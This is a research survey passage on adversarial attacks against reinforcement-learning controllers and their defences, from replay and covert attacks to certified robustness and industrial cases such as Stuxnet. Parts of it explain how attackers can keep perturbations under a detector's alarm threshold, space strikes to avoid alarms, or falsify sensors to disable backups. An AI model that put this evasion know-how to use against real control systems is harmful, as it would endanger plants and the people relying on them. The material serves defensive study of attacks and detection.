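Control engineers studied hidden attacks before reinforcement learning became common. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker sends false sensor readings to the controller and harmful commands to the plant. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) describes two well-studied versions, which differ in how much the attacker must know.

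In a *replay attack*, the attacker records readings during normal operation and plays them back later. The attacker doesn't need to know how the plant works. Consecutive readings are consistent with each other because they come from the real plant, but they don't respond to the controller's current commands. The owner can detect the attack by adding small random changes, called a watermark, to the commands and checking whether the readings reflect them.

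In a *statistical-duplicate attack*, the attacker knows the plant's dynamics completely and generates new readings that respond to the commands, much as in a perfect illusory attack. Simple watermarking may fail against this attack unless the owner can keep the random changes secret.

Other attacks alter the plant in ways that its sensors don't register. Suppose a tank has a heater at each end and a sensor that measures only the average temperature. An attacker who turns one heater up and the other down can overheat one end while the reading stays the same, but must know how strongly each heater affects the sensor. In a *covert attack*, the attacker changes a command and subtracts its expected effect from the later readings. If the plant is linear, the effects of different commands add up, so a perfect model of the plant makes the subtraction exact. Any error in the model leaves a discrepancy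 in the readings. The attack is sequential because each correction depends on all the false commands before it.

Few attackers have a perfect model. Rani and Franceschetti therefore consider one who first learns the plant's behaviour by watching, and a victim that has only an estimated Q-function, Q̂. Their detector averages

Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′)

separately for each state and action, where r is the reward and s′ the next state that the victim observes. In normal operation, these averages settle near zero, apart from the errors in Q̂. If the attacker's model sends the victim to false states with the wrong values, they move away from zero.

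Detection without false alarms is guaranteed only if the attacker's mistakes shift the expected value by more than 2(1 + γ)e for every state and action, where no value in Q̂ is wrong by more than e. With γ = 0.99 and e = 1, that is about 4 points. The guarantee fails if the attacker's model is exactly right for even one combination of state and action, though the detector may still catch the attack elsewhere. Rani and Franceschetti extend the result to attackers who interfere only now and then. However, the proof covers what happens as the number of observations grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee an alarm in time to prevent damage.

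### How long an attack can stay hidden

How quickly an alarm comes depends on how much evidence each attacked step provides. A cumulative-sum detector, like the alarm rule in the tests of illusory attacks, keeps a running total S. Suppose it measures prediction errors in units of their normal spread, and updates the total at each step by the rule

S ← max(0, S + error − 0.5).

The detector raises an alarm when S reaches 13.8. Normal errors average zero, so S keeps falling back towards zero. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, false alarms are at least a million steps apart on average, because 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. An attack that adds 1 to every error raises S by 0.5 per step and sets off the alarm after about 28 steps.

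An attacker who adds the same error to n steps in a row stays below the threshold, on average, only if that error is less than 0.5 + 13.8/n:

| Attacked steps in a row | Largest added error below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 0.53 |

Each step of an attack gives the detector another chance to catch it, so an attacker who needs 40 steps to do harm must keep each error much smaller than one who needs four. A planner can do this by making the false observations consistent, as an illusory attack does. A planner who tries only to maximize damage, and needs many steps to cause it, gives the detector more chances than an attacker who attacks at a single step.

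Spacing the attacks out also helps the attacker avoid detection. An added error of 3 raises S by 2.5, and S takes about five normal steps to fall back. Strikes at scattered critical moments may therefore never trigger the alarm. The same strikes on consecutive steps would give the victim no time to recover, but they would trigger the alarm at the sixth strike because S would not fall between them.

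*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* sets out the general rule. If false alarms are rare, even the best detector needs, in the worst case, about

ln(average number of steps between false alarms) / information per step

steps to notice an attack. The information per step is the KL divergence between what happens under attack and what would normally happen. In the example with an added error of 1, it is 0.5, which again gives 28 steps. Limiting the size of a perturbation doesn't directly limit this information, since the same small change to a command may disappear in a noisy plant and stand out in a quiet one. In a simulation of stock management, an attack with a limit on information took about three times as long to detect as one with a limit on size, although both did similar damage. Both attacks planned ahead.

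A single-shot attack may not need to stay hidden. If one wrong steering command is enough to crash the car, as in Sun and colleagues' racing simulator, an alarm at the next step could come too late. In the numerical example, an extra alarm for any single error above 5 would catch many large, isolated perturbations but would add about one false alarm every 3.5 million steps. The alarm would prevent the damage only if the system could replace the suspicious observation before the policy acted on it, as the frame predictor and the denoiser do. If the attacker alters the command instead of the observation, a detector that relies on sensor readings can't detect the change until the car has moved.

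## Does a defence against one kind protect against the other?

A defence against one kind of attack protects only partly against the other. Policies hardened against one-step attacks usually do better than ordinary policies under planned attacks, but planned attacks often reduce their return more than one-step attacks do. Training against a planning attacker can help with both kinds if that attacker finds the weaknesses a later one would exploit.

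### Limiting how far an action can move

One defence against false observations is to train a policy whose actions hardly change when its observation does. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to ordinary training. For a single steering angle, the penalty in state s is proportional to

max over ŝ in B(s) of (π(s) − π(ŝ))² / σ²,

where B(s) again contains every observation within the per-step budget. The maximal action difference attack maximises this same quantity, so the training directly limits what that attack can achieve. For DQN policies, the penalty stops falling once the preferred action keeps the highest Q-value, by a small margin, under every allowed perturbation.

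The next year, Zhang and colleagues tested policies trained with this penalty against both kinds of attack. The table shows average returns at the same budgets as before.

| Robot | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
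| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

Maximal action difference did almost no harm on Ant and HalfCheetah, and it cut the return by at most 28% on the other two robots. The learned adversary, which plans ahead, cut the return by between 17% and 71%. On Hopper, the one-step Robust Sarsa attack did nearly as much damage as the learned adversary, so some of the difference comes from estimating harm rather than from planning ahead. The penalty raised the return under the learned adversary on all four robots, but PA-AD, a stronger planner, later pushed the Ant policy's return below zero.

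The smoothness penalty can greatly reduce a policy's return when nobody attacks. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary policy had a return of 7,117, and the policy trained with the penalty had about half that. On Humanoid, however, the penalty raised the return without an attack from 5,271 to more than 6,400.

Oikarinen and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss. For a DQN policy, they compute the highest and lowest Q-value each action could have under any allowed perturbation. The adversarial loss penalises overlap between the chosen action's Q-value range and the ranges of worse actions. In the game RoadRunner, their policy scored 39,560 when an attacker could change each pixel by three grey levels, compared with 20,170 for Zhang and colleagues' policy. Without an attack, the two policies scored 44,495 and 45,870 respectively. But these tests used only one-step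 attacks, so the scores don't show how either policy would perform against a trained planner.

### Training against an attacker

Another approach is to train the victim under attack. Early attempts used one-step attacks, and many failed badly. One DQN policy for Pong was attacked on half its frames during training. It still lost every point when Zhang and colleagues attacked it, and its score without an attack fell from 21 to about 10.

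In 2021, Zhang and colleagues replaced the one-step attacker with a learned one. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. The victim stays fixed while the adversary learns to lower its return.
2. The adversary stays fixed while the victim learns to earn more under attack.

The adversary therefore keeps adapting as the victim improves. Researchers have since tried adversarial training on voltage control in power grids. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the return without an attack and the second is the lowest return under any of six attacks, including the learned adversary. "Memory" means the policy uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

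| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Against a one-step attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
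| Alternating | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Alternating, with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Alternating, with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Training against a one-step attack gave little protection, and on Hopper and Walker2d it left the victim worse off than ordinary training did. On each of the four robots, alternating training without memory did better than this, the smoothness penalty alone did better still, and the combination in the last row did best. The combination's normal return was at most 14% below that of ordinary training.

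The two methods probably combine well because they fix different faults. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. A planning adversary also exposes risky behaviour in the policy itself, such as walking so close to a trap that one wrong step is fatal.

### Why the defender needs a memory

An attacker who sees the true state doesn't need memory to plan an optimal attack on a fixed, memoryless victim. The victim's problem is harder because it sees only the false observation. Even if the attacker never changes its rule, the victim's problem is partially observable, so its best policy usually depends on past observations and actions.

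Suppose the lane-keeping car's position reading can be wrong by up to 20 cm. A reading of 30 cm right of centre means the car is between 10 and 50 cm to the right. The next reading is 0, and the car hasn't moved sideways. Alone, this reading would put the car anywhere from 20 cm left to 20 cm right. Together, the two readings place it between 10 and 20 cm to the right, so a controller that remembers the first one can correctly steer left.

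Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that sometimes no memoryless policy is the best defence in every state, because protecting one state means giving up return in another. Acting at random can also beat every deterministic policy. In their three-state example, an attacker who swaps the observations makes the normally optimal policy choose the wrong action every time, so it gets no reward. A policy that ignores its observations and picks actions at random still gets some.

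In the small grid where an attacker repeatedly sent the victim into a trap, a policy with eight internal memory states earned almost the full reward against the same attacker. But memory alone isn't a defence. In the table above, an ordinary policy with memory still had a negative return on Ant and HalfCheetah under the strongest attack, because its training hadn't taught it to detect false observations.

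Another way to use memory is to keep a *belief*, here the set of true states that fit everything the victim has observed and done so far. In 2024, Sun and Zheng proposed choosing the action a that maximises

min over m in the belief of Q(m, a),

which is the action with the best worst case. Their method uses this rule both to train the Q-function and to act. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated the two uses and found that acting by the rule provides most of the protection. They trained 500 agents on a grid of 5 by 5 cells and compared each agent's worst result under the two ways of acting. Switching from the ordinary rule to the worst-case rule improved that result for 89.6% of the agents. Training by the worst-case rule added a smaller gain. In CartPole, the rule even protected an ordinary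 policy with no retraining. The policy kept the maximum score of 500 under a one-step search attack that otherwise cut it to 300.

Venkatesh and colleagues ran one-step and planned attacks against the same defences on a continuous version of the grid. The search attack tries 32 perturbations and keeps the one that leads the agent to choose the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

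| Attack | Ordinary policy | Worst case over the belief | Worst case without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.08 | 3.67 | −0.55 |
| Gradient (one-step) | 4.06 | 4.02 | −2.86 |
| Search (one-step) | −20.75 | 1.98 | −26.02 |
| Learned (planned) | −18.12 | 1.34 | −28.22 |

The search attack and the learned attacker did similar damage to each policy, so planning made little difference here. Memory made a large difference, as the version without it did worse than an ordinary policy under both strong attacks. That version considers every state within the budget of the latest observation, even implausible ones.

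The learned attacker in this test couldn't see the victim's belief, so the 1.34 may be too favourable. On the small grid, the pessimistic agents averaged −159 against attackers who saw only the true state and −435 against attackers who also saw the belief. So a defence that uses memory makes memory useful to the attacker too.

Caution can also do more harm than the attacks it prevents. With no attacker on the small grid, an ordinary agent averaged 7.35 and the fully pessimistic one averaged −687, because in about 70% of episodes it never committed to a route and reached the 1,000-step limit. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect this happened because a one-cell error is large on such a small map. The harm was slight on the continuous grid and absent in CartPole. Each decision took 2 to 34 times as long as usual, and in the continuous tasks the victim needed an exact model of how its environment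 behaves.

### Perturbations that change slowly

Most of these defences assume that a perturbation can point left at one step and right at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, argue that real disturbances such as wind seldom behave like this. Their attacker has to satisfy two limits:

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ − pₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ε̄.

Here pₜ is the perturbation at step t, and ε̄ is usually a fifth of ε, so going from a full push left to a full push right takes ten steps.

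One of the attacked policies came from worst-case-aware training, which estimates how low the return could fall but doesn't train an attacker to do so. The simulated robot kept its balance under independent perturbations but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones. A steady push in one direction may be harder to correct than pushes that partly cancel out.

Despite this result, coupled attacks can't be stronger in principle. An attacker without the second limit could choose the same perturbations, so a policy that withstood every independent attack of size ε would also withstand every coupled one. The earlier tests must have missed a damaging attack that was already available. Liang and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Their attack on the worst-case-aware policy was strongest at a small ε̄ and grew weaker as they loosened the limit, which couldn't happen if the attacker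 always found the best plan. The limit seems to help the attacker by leaving fewer plans to search.

The defence GRAD builds a collection of victims and a collection of attackers. In each round, it finds a mixture of victims and a mixture of attackers where neither side would gain by switching to another choice from its collection. It then trains a new victim against the mixture of attackers and a new attacker against the mixture of victims, and adds both to the collections. In plain alternating training, the victim faces only the latest attacker and may forget how to handle older ones.

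GRAD's average return on five simulated robots was 45% higher than that of the strongest competing defence under coupled attacks on observations. When the attacker instead altered the actions of the Humanoid robot, GRAD led by 40% under coupled attacks and 17% under independent ones. GRAD and the other defences had similar returns without an attack, but training GRAD takes several rounds and a lot of computing.

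Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, apply the idea to policies with a separate safety cost. They let the limit on change grow:

ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖.

Two perturbations of size ε can differ by at most 2ε, so the limit on that difference stops mattering once it reaches 2ε. If the limit starts at ε/5, α is 0.1 and the attacker uses the full budget, this happens after 18 steps. The "coupled" attacker may therefore be an ordinary one for most of a long episode.

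TCRL trains a network to estimate the safety cost if the attack continues, much as U estimates the return, and keeps that estimate below a threshold. It also discourages rewards that follow a predictable pattern over time, which makes them harder for an attacker to model. The table compares the safety costs of a TCRL policy and a policy hardened against a one-step attack that maximises cost.

| Task | Hardened policy, one-step attack | Hardened policy, coupled attack | TCRL, one-step attack | TCRL, coupled attack |
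|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.58 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 4.58 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 2.74 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

In two of the four tasks, the hardened policy broke the safety rules far more under the coupled attack, while in the other two its cost barely changed. TCRL had a higher cost than the hardened policy under the one-step attack in every task. Each defence did best against the kind of attack it had trained for. (The robust driving policy that was hit harder by altered inputs than by delays is a less certain example, since it may have lacked its protection.)

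The last column probably makes TCRL look more robust than it is. The coupled attack is meant to lower the reward as well as raise the cost, but TCRL policies earned more under it than without any attack, for example 900 instead of 760 in Car-Run. It also harmed them less than the one-step attack did, so it was evidently far from the strongest possible attack on them. Without an attack, TCRL earned 7% to 17% less reward than a policy with no robust training, and the hardened policy earned 6% to 31% less.

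### From safe actions to a safe episode

Every result so far depends on which attacks researchers tried. A *certificate* is a proof that covers all perturbations within a budget, including those no one has found. The simplest kind proves that no allowed perturbation changes the victim's action in a given state.

If every action in an episode has such a certificate, the attacker can't change the first action, so the second state stays the same, and so on to the end. The trouble starts when a few actions lack one. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, and 990 of its actions have certificates. It is tempting to conclude that an attacker can take about 10 points. But if the first unprotected action comes at step 50 and puts the car in a ditch, the attacker takes 950. The 940 certificates for later steps describe a drive that never happens. **A high share of certified actions doesn't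 guarantee a high return.**

Limits on how much each action can change have the same weakness. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that even the best attack can't lower the value of any state by more than

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D.

R is the largest reward in absolute size. D is the largest shift in action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause, measured from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the bound is about 19,800 × D. A 1% shift gives a bound of 198, which guarantees nothing if rewards are never negative, because the victim then can't earn more than 100 in total. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10 points would require a shift below about 0.05%. The bound covers planned attacks, and it is large because small changes can add up over a long episode.

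Oikarinen and colleagues found a practical example in RoadRunner. One of Zhang and colleagues' policies had certificates for 60% of its actions and scored 44,300 under a gradient attack. Its score fell to 0 when Oikarinen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could force the worst action the certificates didn't rule out at every step. Their own policy, with 99.4% of its actions certified, scored 45,770 in the same test. The test may be too harsh, since an attacker may be unable to induce some of the actions that the certificates don't rule out.

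The test also looks only one step ahead, picking the action with the lowest Q-value each time. To measure what planning would add, it was compared with a search of every possible action sequence in 80 frames of the game Freeway. The search was kept this short because the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. At three of five budgets, the two methods always agreed on whether the victim could be stopped from scoring. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and in the rest the one-step test missed a sequence that would have stopped the victim.

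Other certificates cover the return directly. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds random noise with spread σ to every observation before the policy acts. Suppose the noisy policy earns at least x points with probability p. Under any attack whose total L2 size over the episode is at most B, that probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Repeating this for every x gives a lower limit on the expected return. The attacker may choose each perturbation in light of everything that has happened so far, so the guarantee covers planned attacks as well as one-step ones.

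The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker's total budget B grows. If p is 95%, the guarantee falls to 74% when B equals σ and to 36% when B is twice σ. An attacker who perturbs 1,000 steps equally reaches B = σ with only about 0.03σ per step. If the attacker can change each of those observations by σ, the total is about 32σ and the guarantee is close to zero. The victim also has to act on noisy observations even when there is no attack, which can lower its normal return.

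Later papers prove different guarantees. *CROP* (2021) bounds either the average return or a chosen percentile of the return, and also obtains an absolute lower bound on the return by treating each state separately. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers attacks on actions as well as observations, again under one total budget. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) aims to make a bound on the expected return hold for larger perturbations.

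### Repairing the command

Defences that make a policy's response to false observations more stable cannot stop someone from changing a command after the policy has issued it. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) therefore places a second small network, the monitor, between a drone's controller and its motors. The monitor can replace any command. It compares each one with the drone's recent movements and the controller's expected state, then sends a corrected version to the motors.

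The monitor learns in two stages. In simulation, a "teacher" version receives data on which command the attack changes and by how much. A "student" version then learns to make the same corrections from only the drone's movements and past commands, since a real drone wouldn't have the teacher's data about the attack.

In simulated flights, the attacker added an error to one of four commands: pitch, roll, thrust or overall speed. Drones with the monitor completed 95% of missions on average and never crashed. Drones with ARMOR, a defence against false sensor readings, completed about 50%. With errors in all four commands at once, drones with the monitor completed 67% of missions, while every drone with ARMOR was lost. The comparison favours the monitor, because ARMOR wasn't designed for attacks on commands. In training without attacks, the monitor didn't reduce the reward the controller reached.

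Salehi and Pattabiraman also tried errors in the roll command that grew gradually, and the drones with the monitor completed every mission. But these errors followed a fixed pattern whatever the drone did. The experiments didn't include an attacker who plans, who could learn how the monitor responds and look for errors that it corrects badly. Someone who can alter commands after they leave the monitor gets past it without any planning.

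## How do the two kinds compare against real control systems?

Most comparisons of planned and one-step attacks use games or simulated robots. Many real control systems correct small errors on their own or have a backup controller, and attackers cannot practise by crashing a working plant thousands of times. In 2026, researchers simulated attackers who block a controller's commands and found that planning helped them a lot on one machine and hardly at all on another.

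### Where learned controllers run

Cooling offers some of the clearest cases of reinforcement learning in real control systems. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues (2025), who trained a controller on recorded data, used it in a working data centre and reported energy savings of 14% to 21%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials that saved 9% and 13% in two commercial buildings. Google's data centres are a more famous but less certain example. Evans and Gao reported in 2016 that following a neural network's recommendations had cut cooling energy there by 40%. The survey doesn't count this as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, since the system may have used predictive control instead.

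Other controllers do not yet operate real equipment. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built one for the chilled-water valves in hotels. It runs in "shadow" on 104 units, computing commands that are never carried out, so an attacker who fooled it today would not move any valves.

Trials can also go worse than simulations predict. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-day trial in the heating network of a research factory. In simulation, the learned controller supplied energy for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the factory's usual rules. In the real factory, energy cost 8.6 cents with the controller and 8.3 with the rules, and the controller missed its temperature target by 3.5 °C instead of 1.1 °C. The two real runs started from different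 conditions, so the comparison is only approximate. According to the paper, most related studies are done only in simulation.

Learned policies also control some physical robots. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, cite drone racing and four-legged walking as successes of reinforcement learning. They also list driving, power electronics and energy management as applications of learning-based control in general, but the list doesn't show that learned controllers are in daily use in those areas. It is unclear how many run traffic signals, power networks or road vehicles outside trials.

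The gap between simulation and reality affects attackers too. The factory's researchers had calibrated their simulator on real measurements, and its energy totals over two days were within about 6% of the measured ones, but their controller still lost its advantage in the real factory. An attacker who develops a planned attack in a simulator, probably with less data than the owner has, could likewise find that it works less well on the real system.

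### What attackers have done to industrial plants

The attacks on learned controllers in these studies were all experiments by researchers, so they show what is possible but not how often anyone tries it. Recorded attacks on conventional plants, which did not involve reinforcement learning, give a better idea of what determined attackers can achieve.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that reached the industrial computers controlling centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. While it interfered with the centrifuges, it played back readings from normal operation, so the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Stuxnet counts as a planned attack here because its false readings hid the effects of its false commands. It had access to both readings and commands, which many of the strongest planned attacks in the research literature also require.

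Attackers have also targeted backup systems. In 2017, the Triton malware infected the emergency shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It triggered a shutdown, which led to its discovery.

Neither group had to fool a neural network. An attacker who can send commands to a machine has little reason to mislead the policy that normally sends them. Attacks on observations matter most when the attacker can change a policy's inputs but not its outputs, for example by placing an object in front of a camera.

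### What decides whether an error matters

A system is open-loop stable if it settles down when its controller stops responding. A hotel room is stable in this sense because it drifts slowly towards a new temperature if a cooling valve sticks. An upright pendulum is unstable because it falls over without control. In the pendulum simulated in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), a deviation can grow by up to 22% every 0.05 seconds without fresh commands, so it can double in less than 0.2 seconds. One false reading could therefore topple the pendulum within the five minutes between the hotel controller's commands.

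The same machine can tolerate some errors and not others. Salehi and Pattabiraman added errors to the commands of a simulated drone whose learned controller had no protection. Errors in the roll command, which tilts the drone sideways, caused a crash in 80% of flights. Errors in the thrust command caused a crash in only 3% of flights, although they left the drone further from its target on average (0.61 metres, compared with 0.42). A drone at the wrong height can usually climb or descend again, but one that has tilted too far may be unable to recover.

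Actuator limits restrict how much damage a single command can do. The hotel's valves can move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, so no single command can be disastrous. But each move starts where the last one ended, so a series of commands can close a fully open valve in as little as 50 minutes. A one-step attacker who always pushes towards "closed" would also close it. Planning would help more if the attacker wanted the valve closed at a particular time, such as the hottest part of the afternoon.

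Actuator limits also restrict recovery. The learned controllers that Haroon's group attacked have a conventional backup that is proven to bring the machine back towards balance, but the proof holds only while the necessary correction is within the actuator's range. If an attacker pushes the machine far enough from balance, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the backup works perfectly.

Backups matter because, as Schoellig's group points out, reinforcement learning without a model of the system does not guarantee stability. One common remedy is a safety filter, which changes an unsafe action as little as possible before it reaches the machine. The research factory uses a simpler method. If its storage tank goes outside 45 to 85 °C during production, the old rules take over until it is back in range. The learned controller in the two commercial buildings hands back control when it has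 no safe action left.

With such a backup, an attacker who fools only the learned controller can waste energy or wear out equipment, but will find it harder to overheat the tank. To do more, the attacker must also keep the backup from reacting, for example by falsifying the temperature it checks. Schoellig and colleagues note that the safety methods they review assume a controller that knows the true state. If the policy and the backup read the same sensor, one false reading can mislead both. The attacker then has to keep the reading believable while the real temperature rises, which takes planning.

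### Planned and greedy attackers on a wireless link

Haroon and his colleagues compared a planning attacker to one with a simpler strategy, giving both the same view of the machine. The attackers can only block the wireless link between controller and machine, and can't change any data. While the link is blocked, the actuator keeps applying the last command it received.

The machines, all simulated, were an upright pendulum, a pole on a moving cart, and a drone that flies in a vertical plane. Each was paired with one conventional controller, which sends a new command at every time step, and three learned ones, which also decide how long to wait before the next command, for 12 pairings in total. Training rewarded the learned controllers to different degrees for sending fewer messages. Their backup couldn't help during a block because its commands couldn't reach the actuator either.

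There were three attackers:

- The *planned* attacker is a DQN policy that chooses how long to block, from zero to eight time steps. It earns reward when the machine becomes less stable or fails, and pays a penalty for blocking.
- The *greedy* attacker predicts one step ahead. If the machine would become less stable without a new command, it blocks for eight steps.
- The *fixed-rhythm* attacker blocks for four steps at every other decision, whatever the machine is doing.

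The table shows the average seconds of blocking each attacker needed in episodes where the machine failed. Brackets show the percentage of episodes that ended in failure, where the paper gives a figure below 100%. The number after "learned" is the weight that training gave to saving messages.

| Machine and controller | Fixed rhythm | Greedy | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, conventional | 1.400 (3%) | 1.076 (87%) | 1.136 |
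| Pendulum, learned 1 | 1.548 | 1.044 | 1.064 |
| Pendulum, learned 6 | 1.986 | 1.076 | 1.119 |
| Pendulum, learned 14 | 2.572 | 1.048 | 1.130 |
| Cart and pole, conventional | no failures (0%) | 0.889 (95%) | 0.876 |
| Cart and pole, learned 1 | 0.592 | 0.890 | 0.545 |
| Cart and pole, learned 6 | 0.342 | 0.861 | 0.320 |
| Cart and pole, learned 14 | 0.606 | 0.906 | 0.396 |
| Drone, conventional | 1.994 | 2.074 (58%) | 0.755 |
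| Drone, learned 1 | 0.602 | 1.558 | 1.068 |
| Drone, learned 6 | 0.637 | 1.846 | 1.237 |
| Drone, learned 14 | 0.920 | 1.830 | 0.654 |

**The planned attacker caused a failure in every episode of all 12 pairings.** The greedy attacker did so in nine, and all three exceptions involved a conventional controller. (One of the learned controllers, "learned 6" on the cart, drops the pole in 31% of episodes even without an attack, so its row is less informative.)

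The two attackers differed most on the drone with a conventional controller. The greedy attacker blocked commands almost constantly but still failed to bring the drone down in 42% of episodes. The planned attacker usually let the first command through, then blocked in one or two bursts. This probably worked because the actuator kept applying a correction meant for a single time step, which pushed the drone too far the other way. The drone can also fail in three ways, by tilting too far or by leaving its permitted range sideways or vertically, which gives an attacker more options.

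On the pendulum, the greedy attacker needed slightly less blocking time than the planned one in all four pairings, although it failed in 13% of episodes against the conventional controller.

In two of the drone pairings, the fixed rhythm needed only about half as much blocking as the planned attack. The planner could have used the same rhythm, so it had not found the best plan. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the planner's reward, which counts every loss of stability, however small, and so encourages constant blocking near the point of balance. The fixed rhythm also happened to match when these two controllers sent commands. The planner's results in these pairings varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.87 and 0.75 seconds.

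The blocking times make the planner look somewhat better than it is, because it was the only attacker with a reason to save blocking time. The greedy attacker is also a crude one-step attacker, because it looks one step ahead but commits to blocking for eight, and it never compares a short block with a long one. A better one-step attacker would simulate each possible block to its end, assume that no others follow, and pick the most harmful. It might have narrowed the gap with the planner on the drone.

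The planner didn't need precise measurements of the drone. Haroon's group retrained it to attack the "learned 14" controller using noisy measurements, and then using positions without speeds. It still brought the drone down every time, with between 0.47 and 0.68 seconds of blocking. It did best with moderate noise, even better than with perfect measurements, but the difference probably comes from luck in training, since an attacker can always ignore extra information.

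### How few blocked steps can cause a failure?

The same paper gives a lower bound on the number of blocked steps. It measures a machine's distance from balance with a Lyapunov function, also written V but distinct from the value function. This V is zero at balance and grows with the square of the deviation. V₀ is its value at the start, and V_crit is its lowest value at the edge of the safe region.

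Let G be the largest factor by which a deviation can grow in one blocked step. Because V depends on the square of the deviation, N blocked steps can multiply it by at most G²ᴺ. A failure therefore requires V₀ · G²ᴺ to reach V_crit, which means

N ≥ log(V_crit/V₀) / (2 log G).

For the pendulum, log(V_crit/V₀) is 3.29, so V has to grow about 27-fold. G is 1.22, and its natural logarithm is about 0.199. Dividing 3.29 by twice that logarithm, 0.398, gives 8.3, so the attacker needs to block at least 9 steps, or 0.45 seconds. The bound covers any schedule of blocking, planned or not, because the controller's actions between blocks can only reduce V.

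Real failures took many more steps than the bound. Another test used an attacker who starts at once and blocks for a set number of steps without a break. On the pendulum, this attacker needed 30 steps to cause a failure in 95% of episodes. It also needed 30 steps on the cart and pole, where the bound was 3. For the drone, the bound was 5, but even 80 steps caused a failure in only 91% of episodes. The bound is low because it assumes that the deviation always grows as fast as possible.

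The bound is still not a guaranteed safety margin, because it describes a simplified, linear version of the machine and assumes that the actuator is holding the command for the balance point. If the actuator is holding a strong push in the wrong direction, the real machine could fail sooner.

### Why one long block often works best

Papers from 2015 and 2017 had already proved that, for linear systems whose controllers act at regular intervals, an attacker who can block a fixed number of steps does the most damage by blocking them consecutively. Suppose, for illustration, that a deviation grows by 20% in each blocked step and shrinks by 30% in each open one. Six blocked steps in a row multiply the deviation by 1.2⁶, or about 3. With one open step after each of the first five blocked steps, it is multiplied by about 3 × 0.7⁵, or 0.5, so the machine ends up closer to balance than it began.

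Haroon's group extended a weaker form of this result to controllers that choose when to send their next command. They proved that consecutive blocking gives the highest *upper limit* on the deviation, but the actual deviation may be larger under another schedule, as with the drone.

The theorem helps explain why planning gained so little on the pendulum. If the best plan is to start blocking and not stop, an attacker can follow it without looking far ahead, and the greedy attacker nearly does. Against the conventional controllers of the pendulum and the cart, the planner also learned to block in one long burst from the first step, and it needed about as many steps as the attacker that always blocked from the start. A planner has more to gain when leaving a step unblocked can also help the attack, by letting through a command that will do harm if it lasts too long.

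### Voltage control

Electricity networks differ because they recover from some errors almost immediately. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) attacked a learned controller on a standard simulated network with 123 connection points, or buses. The controller sets inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour to keep every bus within 5% of its nominal voltage. The attacker could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value.

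The study compared two one-step attacks: the fast gradient sign method, and projected gradient descent with 20 gradient steps per perturbation. The table covers 50 simulated days.

| | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |

The more thorough search caused 81% more violations but reduced the reward less, because the reward also includes energy losses and wear from switching. An operator who ranked the two attacks by reward alone would misjudge which was more dangerous to the network.

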